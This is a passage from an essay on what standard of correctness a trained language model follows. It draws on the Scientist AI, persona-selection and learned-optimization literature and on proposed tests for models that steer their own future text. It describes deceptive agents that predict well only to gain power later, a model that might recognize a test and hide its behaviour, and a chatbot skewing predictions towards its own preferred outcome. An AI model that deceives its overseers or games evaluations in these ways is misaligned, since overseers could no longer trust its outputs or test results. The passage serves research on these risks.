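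For some statements, more than one forecast could still be right, because releasing a forecast can change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues propose using separate software to look for a forecast that would remain accurate after its release. If there were several, the software would choose among them by explicit rules that the designers set and people could inspect, such as preferring the safest.

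Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor's estimate of "this claim is true" would be about truth, because a single fact can explain many texts, translations and measurements at once, while a misreading of the claim would fail to fit some of them. They treat this as an assumption that experiments need to test. An estimate of "well-informed people would say this" would fit much of the same data, and would differ from the truth only where well-informed people are wrong. They also accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. A network might represent some things as true that it can't express as statements.

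*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that a model can't work out what causes what from observations alone. If two things tend to occur together, either might cause the other, or something else might cause both. To tell which, the model would need to act on the world or start with assumptions about causes. One commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The answer was that such a system would index human knowledge instead of doing science. Bengio and colleagues build in causal assumptions, including the order of events in time, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of what happened when other agents acted. This meets the objection in principle but doesn't show that the assumptions are strong enough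 in practice.

The same essay warns that training on human text would bring back an AI that can play malicious characters. Recording who wrote each claim is meant to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it does. Their paper lists requirements for converting text into records but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In the 2026 interview, Bengio said that a rough first version was still planned and that the mathematical guarantees would require training a model from scratch.

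### An event and its record

An outcome can't train a model until someone or something records it. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a rain gauge misses one rainy day in ten. The gauge records rain on 27% of days, so a forecaster scored against it does best by predicting 27%. The error is small because the forecaster doesn't know when the gauge will fail. If the forecaster knows that leaves have blocked the gauge today, the forecast that scores best is 0%, even in a storm, and a forecaster who tries to predict the rain will score worse than one who tries to predict the reading. More readings from the same gauge would not correct this.

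Forecasting questions have similar gaps. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* notes that newspapers report some events late, including scientific breakthroughs, which makes them easier to "predict". A set of resolved questions can also be misleading even if every answer is right. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by December, and in ten cases it has happened by June. Only those ten questions have answers so far, and all of them are "yes". Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their 2025 test set to questions whose original closing date had passed when they put it together.

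Scientist AI could reduce the problem by recording "the gauge showed no rain" and leaving the predictor to infer whether it rained. But LawZero's examples of factual statements include the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which goes beyond what any one thermometer showed. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind and suggest checking the data and making predictions more cautious.

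The essay about Australia would need a record too. Suppose a training program checks the model's claims against an encyclopedia that misprints the capital as Sydney. A predictor that knew about the misprint would write "Sydney" if it valued agreement with the check, but if it valued the truth, it would write "Canberra" and accept the higher recorded loss.

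## Whether training settles what a model would count as correct

When a training document reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the label "Canberra" is the next token in the corpus, the word the writer chose and the name of the actual capital. A predictor would get the same loss here whichever of these it treated as correct. If the document is a pupil's essay that says "Sydney", the label is still the next token and the writer's word, but it no longer names the capital.

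A predictor that counts its own samples as correct can still fit the training data. Suppose it counts as correct whichever token the program adds to the prefix next. During training the program adds the document's next token, and during generation it adds the sampled one. This predictor would have the same training loss as one whose standard is the corpus, and the two would differ only during generation.

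Low loss is evidence against the model being a predictor that tracks only facts, because such a predictor would do badly wherever people write something false. Low loss doesn't distinguish between the other candidates.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that two models can have the same loss on new text of the kind they trained on, yet continue unfamiliar prefixes in very different ways.

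Their simplest case uses strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an a never comes after a b. The prefix "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, and a model's predictions for it have no effect on its loss. The model might add "bb", which makes the numbers equal, or anything else.

The researchers trained a network on these strings and then gave it prefixes of eight letters that broke the second rule. It made the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They trained two more models with an extra training signal, one from helpful examples and one from misleading ones. All three reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but followed the first rule at very different rates.

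In real text, few prefixes are impossible, but a very rare prefix also has almost no effect on the loss. Suppose the Sydney mistake occurs at a certain point in one document in a billion, and is followed by "As" 70% of the time and "Actually" 30%. A model that swapped these two figures would have 0.34 nats more loss on that token on average, which adds about 0.0000000003 nats to its average loss per document. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model can match the training distribution arbitrarily closely and still lack this ability, even though a model that matched the distribution exactly would have it.

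Even so, models don't seem to treat unfamiliar prefixes arbitrarily. An untrained network never made the numbers equal, so 43.7% is far above chance. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others. If training does settle what a model counts as correct, it probably does so through biases like these.

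### The simplest standard

One possible bias is towards simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues ask how much a network would have to store to have a given goal, assuming that it already understands the world well. Minimizing log loss would take very little, whereas satisfying human preferences would take a lot. But a prediction goal also needs a "camera", an account of which data counts, and some cameras take more to specify than others:

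- A general inductor, which is open to any source for its data, even a simulation, is probably the simplest.
- A predictor with a fixed, physical camera has to store something extra that rules simulations out.
- A deceptive agent, which predicts well only to gain power later, needn't store anything about how developers collected the data. It can work out the most useful answer as it goes. But it does have to store its own aim. An agent that wanted paperclips, for example, would need some way of recognizing paperclips.

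The danger depends partly on whether the deceptive agent's aim is simpler to specify than the data collection. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers keep data collection as simple as possible, to make the harmless goal easier to learn. They also point out that a deceptive agent must understand its own situation, and that this understanding is of little use for predicting ordinary text, at least at first.

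The same reasoning could favour a standard that Hubinger and colleagues leave out of their comparison, "the token that comes next in this sequence". Its description mentions no websites, writers or dates, so it may be simpler than the description of any physical camera. Under that standard, a model's own samples would count as correct. But these are guesses about the length of descriptions that nobody has written down. What is simple for a network also depends on the concepts it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues expect that researchers will have to look inside models to find out how they turn knowledge of the world into predictions.

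A network might also store only a pointer to its goal, such as "whatever this training is for", and infer the details while running. Its standard of correctness could then change with its inferences about its situation, so that it might be the corpus in one conversation and the facts in another.

### The frog and the fly

Philosophers debate a similar question about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are usually flies. A state in its visual system triggers the snap, but philosophers disagree about whether that state represents a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a passing pellet has misrepresented it if the state represents a fly, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving.

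The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories that try to settle such questions by looking at history. On these theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which is usually what natural selection or learning favoured it for. Jerry Fodor objected that flies and small, dark, moving things occurred together in the frog's habitat, so responding to one was as useful as responding to the other.

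The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting something dark and getting fed both helped frogs survive. Karen Neander answers that a frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but never to nutritional value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs didn't have, so she concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what the signal had to correspond to for the systems that use it to do their job, which points towards food.

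Neander's reasoning applies readily to pretraining. The training program compares each prediction with a token in a file. It doesn't check what the capital of Australia is or get input from the writer. If what the training process responded to determines a prediction's function, that function is to match the token in the file. Correctness then depends on the training data rather than the facts, but this leaves open what a prediction should match when there is no file.

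Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria is closer to that situation. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have made a mistake if their function is to indicate mud without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In the ocean the two directions agree, as the candidate standards mostly do in training. The bar magnet makes the directions differ, and generating text does the same to the standards.

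Perhaps there is no single right answer. Bergman (2024) treats some indeterminacy as acceptable in these theories and asks how much they can tolerate. History can still rule out some answers. As Bergman notes, the frog's state doesn't seem to mean "pellet", even though a pellet could trigger it. Similarly, pretraining might rule out the number of paperclips as a model's standard without settling whether the standard is the corpus or the writer.

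### What reinforcement learning might add

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply such theories to language models. They argue that a model's words can refer to real things because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium even though they have never encountered it. On this view, "Canberra" in a generated essay may well refer to the city. But that doesn't tell us which label the prediction should match, because "Sydney" refers to Sydney whether or not it is the correct next token.

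On this view, a model can be wrong about the world only if it has a function that involves the world, and predicting tokens isn't enough by itself. But when developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true, so producing true statements becomes one of the model's functions. A chatbot that calls Sydney the capital of Australia has failed at that function, even if a pupil would have written the same thing.

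More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining could do this in narrow areas such as games. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to keep track of the board, which helped it predict legal moves. An illegal move could then be a mistake about the game, even in a game the network made up. But several moves are usually legal, so the rules don't determine a single correct token.

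The argument about human feedback has the same weakness as the one about the frog. The people ranking answers reward what seems true to them, so on Neander's reasoning the model's function would be to produce answers that convince them. Other writers doubt that world-involving functions matter much. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a network's internal states can correspond to facts about the world without representing them. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models have a conception of truth, so their argument doesn't show that a model has the goal of being accurate.

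Reinforcement learning could also replace a prediction goal. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, but of the kind of text people rate highly. They call this plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could be false. Training might start with a prediction of a helpful person and remove everything except that person's ability to pursue aims. Or it might produce an agent with a simple aim, because such an agent is simpler to specify than exactly the right helpful person. The resulting agent would pursue something other than matching a label. Developers might reduce the risk by mixing in more pretraining or by penalizing large departures from the model's original predictions.

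The effect of further training may also depend on details that don't show in the pretrained model's output. Reizinger and colleagues point out that two networks with different weights can make identical predictions, and that the same further training could then make their predictions differ.

### The case that there is no such goal

The candidates so far differ in what the loss is measured against, but they all depend on the assumption that a model values low loss, which many people think is false.

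Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the opposite view confuses the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. The comparison is again with evolution, which selects for reproduction, although someone solving a maths problem is thinking about maths. Alexander's best evidence comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The task is pure prediction, but the calculation is about line lengths, not loss. But this is only one mechanism, and a predictor that had low loss as a goal could use it just as well.

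Researchers at Anthropic have set out a fuller alternative. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as it does for a character in a novel, but whether the network has goals of its own is a separate matter. They describe a range of views:

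- On the "operating system" view, the network is like a simulation engine. It has no more interest in what the Assistant does than the laws of physics have in what people do.
- On the "router" view, later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. It might switch to whichever one keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters wants that.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

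A predictor that valued low loss would be a sort of shoggoth, though with an unusually mundane aim. If the operating system view is right, the Assistant may care that Australia's capital is Canberra, but the network that simulates it has no standard of correctness.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the Assistant to explain most of a chatbot's behaviour. First, later training may mostly bring out abilities the network already had. Second, the characters learned in pretraining provide a ready-made way to pursue goals, so there is little need for training to build another. The researchers also find that chatbots behave much like pretrained models outside the chat format. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

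However, networks with no pretraining have learned to play superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, so purposeful behaviour doesn't require a character. Developers are also using more reinforcement learning than before. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

One of their examples is a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the digits to send a coded message. Only the last of these suggests a purpose beyond portraying the character. The Sydney sentence could likewise reflect a careless writer or an unlucky sample. It would suggest a loss-valuing predictor only if the model had written it because something easy to predict comes next.

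Some people in AI safety forums reject all this. They hold that a pretrained model is trained to predict the next token and has no other goal. If it seems to aim for something in later text, that is because planning ahead, or imitating people who plan, helps it predict the next token. They contrast pretrained models with chatbots. An early pretrained model asked for a poem that didn't rhyme would write one and then continue with a blog post or some comments, whereas a chatbot would often go back to rhyming, as if aiming for something its training had rewarded.

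The contrast is informative, but a network with no goals would also have drifted on to a blog post. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned against concluding that a network cares about predicting because it was trained to predict. The description of the training is also disputed, since training prepares the network for later tokens as well.

Part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts a purely behavioural definition with Fodor's view that desires are real internal states that cause actions. On a behavioural definition, a pretrained model might count as pursuing low loss because its outputs reliably achieve it. But the same behaviour in training fits several standards of correctness, so we couldn't use this definition to determine which one the model had. On Fodor's view, researchers would have to find an internal state that represented the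 loss and guided what the model wrote.

Researchers have found internal plans in language models. One model chose a rhyme, such as "rabbit", before starting a line of verse. When researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in another rhyme, such as "habit". A similar intervention could in principle test whether a model desires low loss, though a plan to use a rhyme is not itself such a desire.

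### What each standard predicts

The candidates do lead to different text in some situations, and the table compares them in two. In the first, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". In the second, an essay could turn either to the national anthem, which is easy to predict, or to an imaginary beach, which is hard to predict, and we assume that half of human writers would choose each.

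| What the model counts as correct | After the Sydney sentence | Anthem or beach |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sample, ignoring its influence | Whatever it already predicts | No pull towards either |
| Its own sample, counting its influence | Near-certainty about some continuation, true or false | The anthem, if it minimizes total loss and can't make the beach equally predictable |
| The training data | Whatever follows the mistake in similar documents | Half each, unless it also minimizes loss on the text it goes on to write |
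| A human writer's choice | A pupil builds on the mistake, a ghostwriter may correct it | Half each, with the same exception |
| Future text | Whatever the posted versions will say | The anthem more often, if its output influences what people post and it counts that influence |
| The facts | Anything that isn't false | No preference, unless it can choose easier facts to state |
| Nothing, because it has no such goal | Whatever its training or its character leads to | The same, with no extra pull towards easy text |

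The Sydney example is a weak test by itself, because "Actually, the capital is Canberra" could come from a predictor that valued the facts, a predictor of what a well-informed ghostwriter would write, or a network with no goals that was simulating a careful Assistant. Comparing continuations of the same prefix with and without a sign that the model wrote it would help a little, since a mistake is evidence about a pupil only if the pupil made it, not if it came from a sampling error.

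The choice between easy and hard text is more revealing, because a model that merely imitates people should not choose the anthem more often than they do. A commenter on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggested looking for tokens that are rare in the training data but lead to very predictable text. Suppose only 1% of matching documents turn to the anthem, but a model gives it a probability of 30%. Measured against the documents, this raises the model's average loss on the current token by 0.31 nats. If the model then has to continue whatever it samples, and its loss on the rest is 2 nats after the anthem and 150 after the beach, choosing the anthem more often lowers that later loss by about 43 nats on average. If a model consistently accepted a higher loss on the current token for a lower loss later, across many unrelated kinds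 of easy text, that would be hard to explain as imitation.

### Tests of steering and consequence-blindness

Murphy, a co-author of the post, knew of no earlier public experiment that tested a machine-learning model for this kind of trade-off. The post reports a first experiment on fine-tuned models and proposes a more careful one. In the proposed experiment, a model would choose between two options labelled with neutral tokens such as "A" and "B", where one option contains offensive words. Some prompts would lead the model to predict that it will repeat the whole option after choosing, and others wouldn't. If it chose the offensive option less often with the first kind of prompt, that would suggest that later text was influencing the first token. Pairs in which both options were offensive, or neither was, would serve as controls.

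Commenters disagreed about what such a result would mean. One pointed out that a model told to continue a conversation with an inoffensive AI would avoid the offensive option just by predicting well. Another observed that GPT-3 seemed to anticipate the name of an animal when choosing between "a" and "an". But looking ahead like this improves the prediction of the next token, while the test is whether a model predicts the next token less well in order to make later tokens easier to predict.

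*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (HI-ADS, 2020) provides a second kind of test, which checks whether a learning system changes its own future inputs in order to do better. In the main version, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its current reward but raises the next one. A system that ignores future rewards should never cooperate, so a system that learns to cooperate fails the test. Some systems, including one that used a form of Q-learning (a common reinforcement learning method), failed even though they were designed to count only the current reward. Supervised learners could also fail when an outer process tuned them.

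In 2023, *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposed giving this test to language models, but reported no results. The test was designed for learning methods, not for models that have already been trained, so someone has to convey the goal to the model. A prompt could do this, but a failure might then depend on the wording. Developers could instead train the model further with rewards for the present step only. According to the proposal, a failure after that would be fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous.

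Even then, a language model might cooperate because it was imitating a person who plans ahead. One commenter thought this problem made such tests almost impossible, because nobody could yet distinguish a model's own behaviour from that of a character it was simulating. Another suggested running the test in an invented language, unlike anything in the training data. A capable model might also recognize the test, particularly if it had read the paper, and hide how it would otherwise behave.

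A more recent experiment did find a model's predictions leaning towards particular outcomes, though not towards low loss. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide the model's task. Heads meant a task the model tended to prefer, a probability problem about dice, and tails meant one it tended to avoid, a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When continuing the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the pretrained version of the model usually gave each side about 50%.

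If the coin is fair, the chatbot's prediction has an average loss of 2.37 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A predictor that optimized for accuracy about what users write would not make this prediction. One that counted its own sample as correct might be equally confident, but that would not explain why it favors heads in one version and tails in another. Marks and colleagues offer other explanations: the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, those preferences may affect the text it writes for other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.
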